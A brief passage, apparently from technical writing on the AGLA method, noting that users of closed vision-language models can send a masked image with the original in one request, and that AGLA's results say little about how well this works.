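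Users of a closed model can also send the masked image alongside the original in a single request. How the second image affects the answer then depends on the model, so AGLA's results provide little evidence of how well this would work.
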